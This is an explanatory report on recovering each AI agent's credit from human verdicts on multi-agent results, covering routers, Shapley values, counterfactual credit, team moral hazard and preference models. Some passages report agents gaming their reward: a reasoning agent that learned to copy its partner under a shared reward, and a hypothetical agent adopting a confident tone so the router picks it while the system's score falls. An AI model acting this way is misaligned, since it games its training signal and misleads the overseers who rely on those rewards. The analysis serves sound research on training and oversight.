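# Recovering individual agent credit from human judgments of collective AI outcomes

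## One verdict on the work of several agents

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each member of a group contributed to a shared result. It arises in artificial intelligence when several AI agents produce one result and a person or panel judges it as a whole. An agent is a program, today mostly a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task through a chain of actions. This report calls the person or panel the overseer and the judgment a joint verdict. A joint verdict can be a grade, a thumbs-up or a preference for one report over another, and it does not show which agent earned it.

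### Pipelines and routed pools

In a pipeline, agents work one after another and each builds on what came before. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes a Microsoft product in which one model plans a research task, searches for material and writes a draft, and a second model, which can come from a different company, reviews and improves the draft. The user receives a single report, with no obvious way to tell which of its merits came from the reviewer.

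In a routed pool, a router picks which agent's answer to send out. Some routers choose after all the agents have answered the same request. Others choose before any agent has answered, which avoids running them all. *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two designs on this basis. The router in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) chose before any model answered, sending each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained it partly on how often users preferred its responses and on when they switched models by hand. If every agent answers, the rejected answers remain available for comparison when assigning credit, whereas a router that chooses first leaves only one answer.

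*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) models both pipelines and pools of agents as layers. A pipeline is a chain of layers with one agent in each, and a pool is a single layer of agents that do not see one another's work. Parallel solvers followed by an editor make two layers. Only the system's final output receives a reward.

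Giving all the credit to the agent whose answer a router sends out can reward an agent for being picked rather than for improving the result. In an example from the same paper, a router sends out agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's the rest. Both answers are correct, so the system scores 1 either way, and it would still score 1 without agent 1. Yet a rule that rewards the selected agent gives agent 1 an average credit of 0.8.

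### Why overseers judge the end product

The main reason not to inspect what each agent did is the effort it takes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that much of the value of agents comes from sparing the user from inspecting every intermediate decision, so an overseer who checks each step loses much of that value. The number of steps can also be very large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Moonshot of up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps in one run of its Kimi K2.6 system.

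In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to read the logs of failed runs and name the agent and the step responsible. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on 184 failures, or a little under half an hour per failure. Although they build such systems for a living or study them, they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own annotations. An ordinary user would presumably do worse.

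Showing people the steps does not reliably help them either. In the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a listing of an agent's actions missed small errors with large consequences, and a redesigned interface raised their confidence without much improving their accuracy. A joint verdict based only on the product takes little effort, but it can also be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects, and they often missed the defects while feeling highly confident.

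### What individual credit is for

An overseer who has a verdict on the agents' combined work may still want to know what each agent contributed. Training is the use of this information that has attracted the most research.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, developers fit a second model to predict those judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward.

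A verdict on a single model's work applies only to that model, but Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that a verdict on a team's work has to be traced through several agents and many steps to find what deserves reinforcing. Their example is a planner, a database agent and an analyst, with an evaluator who scores only the final answer. The easy solution is to give every agent the team's score. Ben-Gal and Tong show that this moves each agent in the right direction on average, but the updates are noisy because the score also depends on how the other agents happened to perform. A planner that wrote a bad plan gets a high reward whenever another agent makes up for it. This noise averages out over enough runs, and the hope is that individual credit will reduce the number needed.

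A second use is deciding which agents to replace or drop. The overseer wants to know how a different team would have done, and sometimes the developer can test this directly. Microsoft compared its two-model assistant with the single-model version on 100 research tasks and found that adding the reviewer raised scores for breadth and depth by 3.33 points and for factual accuracy by 2.58. A language model did the grading. With human overseers, every such experiment requires another round of judging.

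To assign blame for a failed run, Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and hold the agent that made it responsible. When they tried to automate the search for this error, their best method for each task found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, using models that are now well out of date. Newer methods do better, though *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still reports much lower accuracy on steps than on agents for every method it compares. A larger collection, Who&When Pro, avoids the need for expert opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers planted errors in successful runs and kept the cases in which the run then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known source. However, each of these failures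 has one cause by construction, whereas in the natural failures several agents had often made mistakes.

All of these methods use the log of the run. An overseer who has only verdicts on results must assign credit to individual agents in some other way.

### A planner, a writer and a checker

In a hypothetical team of three, agent A plans a report, agent B writes it and agent C checks it. An overseer scores the result from 0 to 100.

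Any selection of these agents could in principle do the job. Here, "team" means the agents that take part in a given run (game theorists say "coalition"). The team value v(S) is the expected score of the result when exactly the agents in the set S take part. The score is an expectation because the same team's performance varies, and so do overseers. Three agents can form eight teams, including the empty one.

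| Agents taking part | Team value v(S) | What the overseer would be reading |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | nothing |
| A | 10 | a bare outline |
| B | 40 | a report with no plan behind it |
| C | 0 | nothing, as the checker had no text to check |
| A and B | 70 | a report that follows a plan, errors included |
| A and C | 10 | an outline free of errors |
| B and C | 50 | a report with no plan but fewer errors |
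| A, B and C | 90 | the full team's report |

Alone, the planner, writer and checker would score 10, 40 and 0, for a total of 50. Together they score 90, and the extra 40 points don't belong to any one agent. How much each agent contributes depends on which others are present. The plan is worth 10 points by itself and 30 to a writer who follows it. The checker adds nothing alone or with only the planner, 10 points with only the writer, and 20 with both.

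The overseer, however, normally sees only the 90. In ordinary use the full team does every job, so the other seven rows describe things that did not happen, such as the writer reporting without a plan or the planner producing only an outline. The 90 fits other tables just as well, including one in which each agent adds 30 points whatever the others do and one in which the writer would score 90 alone while the planner and the checker add nothing. A thousand more scores for the full team would settle the last row very precisely but would not help fill in the others. Ben-Gal and Tong prove more generally that two systems can have agents with identical policies and produce identical patterns of reward, even though a given agent's actions affect the reward in only one of them.

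### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz give the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. The total weight loaded in a day is easy to measure, but you can't tell from it how much each man contributed. They called this a metering problem and saw it as one reason firms exist. In a firm, someone specialises in monitoring the team and keeps whatever money is left after paying its members, which gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully. For AI teams, this would mean inspecting each agent's work, which the joint verdict was meant to avoid.

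Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) took up the case in which nobody can watch. Pay can then depend only on total output, and Holmström proved that if the team divides the whole of its output among its members, no rule of division whatever will bring about the efficient amount of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, goes through the reasoning. Let member i choose an effort aᵢ at a private cost cᵢ(aᵢ), let output x rise with everybody's effort, and let sᵢ(x) be the pay of member i. For the group as a whole, effort should increase until the last unit adds exactly as much to output as it costs:

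∂x/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′(aᵢ).

Members who look to their own pay stop where

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′(aᵢ).

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning each member gains the full value of an extra unit of output. But when the payments always add up to x, their slopes add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1 in a team of two or more. With three members and equal shares, a member who could add 3 to output at a cost of 2 would receive only 1, and so chooses to free ride instead of making the effort.

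That derivation covers only smooth pay rules, which is why Border labels it a fake proof. The general argument is about punishment. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount ε. Nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay has to be cut by at least what slacking would have saved them. Near the efficient point, that saving is about ε per person. The deductions must therefore total about n·ε for n members, but a rule that always pays out the whole output can take away only ε in total.

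A team can avoid this problem by not paying out all of its output. Say the efficient output is 90 and reaching it costs each of three members 20. A contract that pays each of them 25 if output reaches 90, and nothing otherwise, makes full effort worthwhile for each member as long as the others do their part. It pays out 75 and leaves 15 with an outsider. However, Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, later found that such contracts do not in general secure the best effort when members dislike risk. *Joint Production in Teams* later showed that sharing out all the output can be efficient if output has enough separate dimensions. Two dimensions are generally enough for three members who each choose one level of effort. This suggests that an overseer who returns several marks can secure efficient effort more easily than one who returns a single number.

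I think most economists would agree that less of this applies to AI agents than the resemblance suggests, because the theorem depends on a fixed sum of money and on members who dislike effort.

[Correction: the last sentence should read "Less than the resemblance suggests, because the theorem depends on a fixed sum of money and on members who find effort costly." I had no source for what most economists would agree on, and the first person does not belong here.]

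A developer can give each of the three agents the full 90 as a training reward, because rewards are just numbers and do not run out. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore do not require training signals to add up to the team's reward.

Something that looks like free riding still occurs. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a pair in which one agent plans and monitors while the other reasons, and both learn from a single reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often just summarised or copied its partner's text, and its measured influence on the next step had shrunk. The pair's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.0 to 74.4, a drop small enough to be noise, so the loss of influence is the better evidence. The paper attributes the laziness largely to a term in the training formula that divides by the number of turns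 and so favours short exchanges. Removing the term reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Unlike Holmström's explanation of why workers slack, this one does not assume that effort is unpleasant.

In economics, *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) estimates what individual economists and inventors contribute when only their teams' output is recorded, by following the same people as they move between teams. For AI agents, there are two main approaches. One derives each agent's credit from axioms that a fair division of the team's value should satisfy, which leads to the Shapley value. The other, monotonic value factorization, learns a score for each agent's possible actions and models the team's value so that it never falls when one of those scores rises.

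## Choosing what an agent's contribution is to mean

An overseer who knew every team value for the planner (A), the writer (B) and the checker (C) would have nothing left to estimate, but there would still be several answers to how much each agent contributed.

One answer is the leave-one-out contribution, the drop in the score when a single agent leaves the full team. The score falls from 90 to 50 without the planner, to 10 without the writer and to 70 without the checker. The contributions are therefore 40, 80 and 20, which add up to 140 for a team that scored 90. Another answer is what each agent adds to an empty team. The planner adds 10, the writer 40 and the checker 0, a total of 50.

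The totals differ from 90 because agents earn some points only jointly. In the example, 20 points need both the planner and the writer, 10 need both the writer and the checker, and another 10 need all three. Leave-one-out credits these points in full to every agent needed to earn them, so it counts the first two amounts twice and the last one three times. Contributions to the empty team omit them. When agents duplicate one another, leave-one-out gives too little credit instead. If either of two agents could produce the right answer alone, removing one doesn't change the result, so both get 0 even though the result is perfect.

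### Why one number per agent is not enough

Ben-Gal and Tong state the conditions that contributions should satisfy, then work out which numbers meet them. Suppose each agent has one fixed number, and the value of every team must equal the sum of its members' numbers. From the values of the one-agent teams, the planner's number must be 10, the writer's 40 and the checker's 0. The planner and writer together should then be worth 50, but they are worth 70, so no choice of numbers works. Such numbers exist only if the team value is additive, meaning that v(S) is the sum of v({i}) over the members i of S.

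Additivity is equivalent to a condition on pairs. For any two agents i and j, and any team S that contains neither,

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S).

The left side is what j adds when i is present, and the right side is what j adds when i is absent. If the two sides are always equal, the value of any team follows from the values of smaller teams, and working up from teams of one shows that a team's value is the sum of its members' individual values. A single pair that breaks the condition rules out giving each agent a fixed number. In the extreme case, two agents are worth 0 each alone and 1 together, so their numbers would have to add up to both 0 and 1.

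The alternative is to let an agent's contribution depend on who is already there. Write Δ(i | S) for what agent i contributes when the team S is in place, and require that the contributions add up to the team's value whichever order its members join in. Only one definition satisfies this:

Δ(i | S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

If the members of S line up in any order and i joins at the end, the contributions of the whole line must add up to v(S ∪ {i}), and those of everyone before i must add up to v(S). The contribution of i must therefore be the difference, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is called i's marginal contribution to S. A team of three has twelve marginal contributions.

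| Agent joining | Joins nobody | Joins one other agent | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (A) | 10 | 30 with B, 10 with C | 40 |
| Writer (B) | 40 | 60 with A, 50 with C | 80 |
| Checker (C) | 0 | 0 with A, 10 with B | 20 |

If the agents join in the order planner, writer, checker, they contribute 10, 60 and 20. In the reverse order, the checker contributes 0, the writer 50 and the planner 40. The contributions in both orders total 90, but the planner contributes four times as much when it joins last.

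People often want a summary, and a single number for each agent can still provide one. The Shapley value, for example, averages an agent's marginal contributions over all the orders in which agents could join the team. But when agents interact, no such summary can reproduce all eight team values, so whoever calculates one has to choose which information to lose.

### What it means for an agent to be absent

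The marginal contributions are unique only for a given v, and v depends on what happens when an agent does not take part. Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two counterfactuals. Under removal, the developer deletes the omitted agents and runs the rest of the system, holding fixed what the remaining agents wrote. Under retention, the omitted agents stay in the system, and the value is an average over everything they might have produced under their current policies.

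The difference can be large. Suppose half of the planner's plans are good and lead to an average score of 96, while the other half are weak and lead to an average of 84. The full team averages 90, and without a planner it would score 50. Removal compares each plan with having no plan, so a good plan gets a credit of 46 and a weak one gets 34. Retention compares each plan with the planner's usual work, so the credits are +6 and −6.

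Removal therefore mostly credits the planner for being present, while retention credits it for the particular plan it wrote. Retention credit always averages to zero over the planner's plans. A planner that wrote the same excellent plan every time would get zero retention credit on every run, even though the team would be far worse off without that planner.

Removal also has a practical problem, since some systems don't run with an agent missing. The table of team values is based on the assumption that without the writer, the overseer would receive a bare outline and give it 10. In a real pipeline, the checker might receive no text and the whole run might stop. The developer then needs a convention for scoring the team without the writer. Scoring the stopped run as 0 makes the writer's leave-one-out contribution 90. Passing on the outline makes it 80, and substituting a cheaper writer with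 whom the team would score 60 makes it 30. All three conventions are defensible, and more data can't settle which one to use. Retention avoids the problem because every agent stays. Removal works well for a router, which can choose among the remaining answers.

Even when the reduced system runs, its value may depend on more than which agents are present. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the same agents can have different effects if the execution order or routing rules change. For example, a checker that reviews the outline before anyone writes does a different job from one that reviews the finished report.

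Their alternative needs no reruns. It uses the log of a single run to trace which agents introduced, passed on or transformed each piece of content that the grading rubric rewards, and divides the credit accordingly. When they then disturbed individual agents, the drops in score mostly followed this measure, but some agents that had supplied little of the content did great damage when they failed. Credit for supplying content can therefore differ from credit based on removing an agent. It also depends on the log, which an overseer with only joint verdicts does not have.

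### Crediting an agent or crediting its action

Researchers on multi-agent learning were comparing agents with absent or average versions of themselves long before language models. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert describe two such rewards, which are the forerunners of removal and retention. The "wonderful life utility" is the team's score minus the score it would have had if a fixed move had replaced one agent's move. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) sets the fixed move to zero, which loosely gives the change in the score as if the agent "had never existed". The "aristocrat utility" compares the agent's actual move with its average move.

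Both rewards subtract a term that does not depend on the agent's own move, so any move that raises the agent's reward also raises the team's score. The subtraction changes how clearly the reward reflects the agent's own effect. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 agents, each deciding whether to include one flawed measuring device in a set whose errors were supposed to cancel out. Agents that all received the team's score had difficulty learning, while those that received the aristocrat utility did best, ahead of a simple search program.

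Later work calls rewards of this family difference rewards. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write the version with a fixed move as

Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ)),

where s is the situation, u is the list of everyone's actions, u₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i. They saw two difficulties. The second term usually requires an extra simulation for each agent, and it is often unclear what the default action should be. Their method, COMA, trains a critic Q, a model that predicts the team's future reward from the situation and all the actions. It then compares the actual action with the average over what agent i might have done, weighted by its policy πᵢ:

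Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′)), summed over agent i's possible actions u′.

This is retention with the other agents' actions held fixed. Foerster and colleagues used it to train units in the video game StarCraft, and it outperformed the other methods of its type they tried. According to *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have widely adopted baselines of this kind.

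A StarCraft unit has a short list of possible actions, but a language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to sum over. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) sample a few alternative messages from the same agent at the same point, let the other agents finish the run after each one, and compare the average results. This is exact apart from sampling noise, as long as the log records everything the later agents depend on. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a pair of agents, one that thinks and one that solves, and compare the actual result with the result without the agent being evaluated.

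A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes both methods as leave-one-out analysis, but only Li and colleagues leave out an agent. Chen and colleagues keep the agent and compare its message with an average that excludes that message.

Chen and colleagues also show that using removal to judge messages shifts the credit of every message an agent could have written at a given point by the same amount, because deleting the agent changes what every later agent reads. Running the system more often does not shrink the shift. In the planner example, the shift is 40 for both good and weak plans. The good plan is ahead by 12 with or without it, so the shift does not affect comparisons between plans.

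The shift matters when comparing agents. The checker's shift is only 20, so a check that is 5 points better than its usual work gets 25 under removal, which is less than the planner's weak plan gets. Chen and colleagues call the shift a bias, which is fair if the aim is to judge messages, but the 40 points are what matter to a developer deciding whether to keep the planner.

### Why paying only the picked agent is biased

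Winner-take-all, the rule that gives the whole score to the picked agent, can give an agent more than its removal contribution. In the earlier example, the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2. Let R₁ be 1 if agent 1's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define R₂ the same way for agent 2. The system scores 0.8R₁ + 0.2R₂ on average. Without agent 1, the router would always send out agent 2's answer and score R₂, so agent 1's removal contribution is 0.8(R₁ − R₂). Winner-take-all gives agent 1 an average of 0.8R₁, which is 0.8 more than its removal contribution whenever agent 2's answer is right.

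| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | System's average score | Average pay of agent 1 | Removal contribution of agent 1 | Return it displaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The last column shows the displaced return, which is what agent 2 loses because agent 1 is there. In every row, agent 1's pay equals its contribution plus the displaced return. When agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, agent 1 does harm but its pay is zero.

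Excess credit misleads training only if an agent can increase its credit by getting the router to pick it more often. Suppose agent 1 is right half the time and agent 2 is always right, and agent 1 learns a more confident tone that raises its chance of being picked from 0.8 to 0.9. Agent 1's average credit rises from 0.40 to 0.45, but agent 2's falls by 0.10, so the system's score falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

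Ben-Gal and Tong prove the general version. The system's expected score is the sum of the agents' expected rewards. Winner-take-all updates each agent to increase only its own expected reward, so the bias in the update is exactly the omitted effect on the other agents' expected rewards. If the router's choice doesn't depend on the answers, an agent can't affect the others' rewards and the bias disappears, but a router that picks at random is of limited use.

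Removal and retention both avoid this bias, although they can disagree about the same run. If agent 1 is right 60% of the time and the router keeps its fixed probabilities, retention credits a right answer with 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, whatever agent 2 wrote. Removal credits it with 0 or 0.8, depending on agent 2. Both are valid for training because each in effect subtracts a baseline from the score that does not depend on what agent 1 wrote. A training update makes some answers more likely and others less likely by the same total amount, so subtracting the same baseline from every answer's reward affects the noise in the update but not its average.

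Under retention, every marginal contribution is a valid training signal, but under removal, only the leave-one-out contribution is guaranteed to be one. The others compare two reduced teams, neither of which is the system that will run. For example, a planner trained on what it adds to an empty team would learn to write outlines that read well by themselves, which may not be the outlines a writer needs.

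### What blame requires

Blame needs yet another counterfactual. An overseer who blames the writer for a poor report usually has in mind a better job by the same writer, and the score without any writer is beside the point. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, therefore start from the gap between the best expected result the agents could have achieved together and the result they do achieve. They call this gap the inefficiency, Δ. For a group S, Δ_S is the improvement the group could have made by behaving as well as possible while everyone else carried on as before. They then consider how to divide Δ, and four of the properties they define are these:

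- Efficiency: the blame adds up to Δ.
- Symmetry: two agents get equal blame if better behaviour by either would help every group of other agents equally.
- Invariance: an agent gets no blame if its better behaviour would never improve what any group can achieve.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent changes its policy and the team does at least as well, with the others unchanged, its blame does not rise.

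Each sounds reasonable, but no method satisfies all four. The proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. They score 0 if both choose 0. They score 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination scores 0.9.

Agent 2 always chooses 0. If agent 1 also chooses 0, the team scores 0, and either agent could have raised this to 2 alone. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets a blame of 1. If agent 1 instead chooses 1, the score rises to 0.9 and agent 2 can no longer improve it. Agent 2's blame is then 0 by invariance, so by efficiency agent 1's blame is the entire remaining gap of 1.1, which is higher than before even though agent 1 improved the result.

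The Shapley value satisfies the first three properties but not performance monotonicity. The simplest alternative, which blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, satisfies monotonicity, but the blame it assigns can add up to far more or less than the total inefficiency. In a simulation with four agents, it assigned too much blame when one agent could have fixed the problem and none when the fix needed two. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise, average participation, which meets weaker versions of efficiency and monotonicity and leaves some of the inefficiency unassigned. If the blame will serve as a penalty, monotonicity seems the worst property to lose, because agents could be penalized for improving. For explaining a shortfall after the fact, an accurate total matters more.

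All of these methods assign credit based only on results. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a driver who runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash that follows, while the other driver could have avoided it by speeding. A method based only on results blames the second driver, who obeyed the law. An overseer who wants agents to follow rules has to check separately whether they do.

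The methods also measure average performance, but overseers often want to know who caused a particular failure. The usual test, which is also used to define the decisive error, is whether the failure would have happened without the agent's action. This test doesn't work when two agents each make a mistake that would have ruined the report on its own, because the report would still be ruined if only one mistake were corrected.

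Philosophers and computer scientists have refined the test, but Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that the refinements still go wrong when agents react to one another. In a known puzzle, an assassin poisons a coffee only after seeing a bodyguard put an antidote in it. Under a leading definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it. The paper's own definition accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. In a simulated card game, correcting for such mistakes changed the agents' shares of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50 to 112%, depending on the method. Random behavior adds a further difficulty, because several causal models can fit all the observed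 probabilities and still differ on what would have happened in a given run.

### Matching the quantity to the purpose

The leave-one-out contribution under removal is the right quantity for deciding whether to drop an agent, but only for one agent at a time. Dropping the planner lowers the team's score by 40 points and dropping the checker lowers it by 20, but dropping both lowers it by 50 rather than 60, because the writer alone still scores 40. Deciding whether to replace an agent requires comparing the present team with the team that has the newcomer in it.

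A fair division has to add up to the score, which rules out the raw leave-one-out contributions, since they add up to 140 and the score is 90. Scaling them down to 90 would give the planner about 26, the writer 51 and the checker 13. Scaling works here, but it fails when agents duplicate one another, because their contributions can all be zero, leaving nothing to scale.

| Purpose | Suitable quantity | In the example |
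|---|---|---|
| Training an agent | The score minus a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output, such as retention or leave-one-out removal | Retention: +6 for a good plan, −6 for a weak one. Removal: 46 and 34 |
| Dropping an agent | Its leave-one-out contribution under removal | Planner 40, writer 80, checker 20 |
| Replacing an agent | The score with the newcomer minus the present score | Needs verdicts on the new team |
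| Dividing the result fairly | An average of marginal contributions that adds up to the score, such as the Shapley value | Three shares that add up to 90 |
| Blame for poor average performance | The improvement that better behaviour would have brought, divided by a rule that gives up at least one of the four properties | Needs the best score the agents could have reached |
| Blame for one failure | Whether the failure would still have happened if the agent had acted differently and the others had reacted | Needs a causal model of that run |

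## Turning human judgments into team scores

The example supplied the eight team values, but a real overseer gives verdicts, which a developer has to turn into numbers before calculating any agent's contribution. Verdicts usually come as ratings, passes and fails, or preferences between two results, and the choice of form can change which agent gets the credit.

### Ratings and pass marks

Ratings need the least work. If an overseer marks many reports by the same team from 0 to 100, the average mark estimates v(S) directly. But a rise from 40 to 50 then earns as much credit as a rise from 80 to 90, whether or not the overseer meant them to be equal. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) shows how equal gains on one scale can be unequal on another, using a drive of 100 km. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding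 up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Rating scales also have a maximum, so a checker who improves a report already marked 95 can earn at most 5 points.

When the overseer only passes or fails reports, each agent's credit depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose the overseer passes every report worth at least a certain mark and fails the rest. A team that passes has a value of 1, and a team that fails has a value of 0. The Shapley value divides the full team's value of 1 among the planner (A), the writer (B) and the checker (C) as follows:

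| Pass mark | Teams that pass | Planner | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | B, AB, BC, ABC | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45 | AB, BC, ABC | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 60 | AB, ABC | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80 | ABC | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every row uses the same reports. At a pass mark of 60, the planner and the writer pass without the checker, so the checker's 20 points no longer count. At 80, only the full team passes, and the checker gets as much credit as the writer.

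Bouyssou and Marchant (2008), in *Additive and decomposable conjoint measurement with ordered categories*, study what such consistent sorting can reveal. Suppose each agent's work has a score and a result is acceptable when the scores add up to more than 0. With two agents, this means s₁ > −s₂. Any increasing function f preserves that inequality, so the scores f(s₁) and −f(−s₂) produce the same verdicts, and the sizes of the original scores can't be recovered. The classical results on additive scores carry over only when there are at least three agents, each with a rich range of options. Verdicts are more informative when the overseer judges inconsistently near the threshold, because the share of results accepted then rises gradually with their quality.

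### Preferences and the Bradley-Terry model

An overseer can also read two reports and say which is better. The usual way to turn such preferences into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the overseer prefers the result of team S to that of team T with probability

P(S over T) = exp(v(S)) / [exp(v(S)) + exp(v(T))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(v(S) − v(T)))].

The chance that S is preferred to T depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and gaps of 1, 2 and 3 in S's favor mean chances of 73%, 88% and 95%. If S wins a share p of the comparisons, the estimated gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of p. Comparisons with a third team can show whether the model fails. If S beats T 73% of the time and T beats the third team 73% of the time, S should beat the third team 88% of the time, and a clearly different result would count against the model.

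Preferences determine the scores only up to an additive constant, because adding 100 to every score leaves the gaps between scores, and therefore the preference probabilities, unchanged. The constant cancels when we calculate an agent's marginal contribution, which is a difference between two scores. However, the scale of the scores depends on how consistent the overseer is. If a hastier overseer's log-odds are half as large, every agent's credit is also half as large, so it is safer to compare agents' shares of the total credit than their raw credits across overseers.

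For the credits to sum to the team's gain, the compared results must include a baseline run with no agents. The marginal contributions in any joining order add up to the full team's score minus the empty team's score, and if the overseer never compares the empty team's result with anything, the data don't determine its score. In the Shapley value, that score affects an agent's credit only through the orders where the agent joins first, which are 1/n of the orders for a team of n agents. Setting the baseline 3 points too low therefore gives each of three agents 1 point too much, which preserves the differences between agents but makes the total 3 points too high.

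An answer from one cheap model is a better baseline than a blank page. An overseer would prefer any report to a blank page every time, and a preference of 100% implies an infinite gap between the two scores. Perline, Wright and Wainer met the same limit in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* with a closely related statistical model, in which a person's log-odds of passing a test item equal the person's ability plus the item's easiness. They applied it to nine yes-or-no items about 490 released convicts and had to leave out the eight people who passed every item. The cheap model's answer wins now and then, which keeps the gap finite. The "empty" team is then that model working alone, and the credits measure the gain over it.

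### Interaction depends on the scale

Interacting agents are complementary if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate worths, and redundant if they are worth less. Which they are can depend on the scale used to measure worth as well as on the agents. For example, suppose a planner and a writer can each be basic or good, and their result is measured on three scales.

| Planner and writer | Score | Base-2 logarithm of the score | 1 − 1/score |
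|---|---|---|---|
| Both basic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the planner good | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the writer good | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both good | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |

On the original scores, each upgrade alone adds 1 and the two together add 3, so the agents are complementary. On the logarithmic scale, each adds 1 and the two together add 2, so their effects are additive. On the last scale, each adds 0.5 and the two together add only 0.75, so the agents are redundant. All three scales put the four results in the same order, so an overseer who had only ranked them would have no reason to choose one scale over another.

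Geneticists have the same problem when they ask whether a gene's effect depends on the environment. According to *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, any non-linear rescaling of an additive outcome creates interactions that a large enough study will detect. *The geometry of G × E* gives a rule for the direction of the interactions that some of these rescalings create. When two agents both help, stretching the top of the scale makes them look complementary, and compressing it makes them look redundant. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* identifies yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor and a ceiling as cases where this matters, and most overseer judgments take one of these forms. For instance, raising a pass rate from 50% to 73% adds 23 percentage points and raising it from 88% to 95% adds only 7, but both increase the log-odds by about 1.

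Shapley credit changes with the scale too. In the table above, the two agents are interchangeable, so each gets half of the gain on any scale. In another example, two basic agents score 1, a good planner with a basic writer scores 2, a good writer with a basic planner scores 32, and two good agents score 64. The planner gets 26% of the gain on the original scores but 17% after taking logarithms. With two agents, the one with more credit still has more on every increasing scale. With three or more, the order of the agents can change, so a ranking of teams does not always determine a ranking of agents.

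A developer cannot always rescale the scores. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that a sum and a product can represent the same ranking, since the exponential of a sum is a product, but that they are no longer equivalent when the numbers are used to calculate expected values. Team values are expected values, so taking logarithms can change which team ranks higher. For example, a team that always scores 50 has a lower average than one that scores 10 half the time and 100 the other half, but a higher average logarithm. If each point is worth a fixed sum of money to the developer, the original scale is the right one, and the interaction on that scale is real.

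If the purpose doesn't determine the scale, a program can search for the increasing transformation that makes the data most nearly additive. Perline and colleagues did this with the parole records and compared the resulting scores with log-odds scores. The two sets correlated at 0.997 for people and 0.985 for items, which is some evidence that log-odds are a sensible default. However, for six of the nine items, the estimated easiness differed between low-scoring and high-scoring people, so the records were only roughly additive.

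### When separate contributions can explain a ranking

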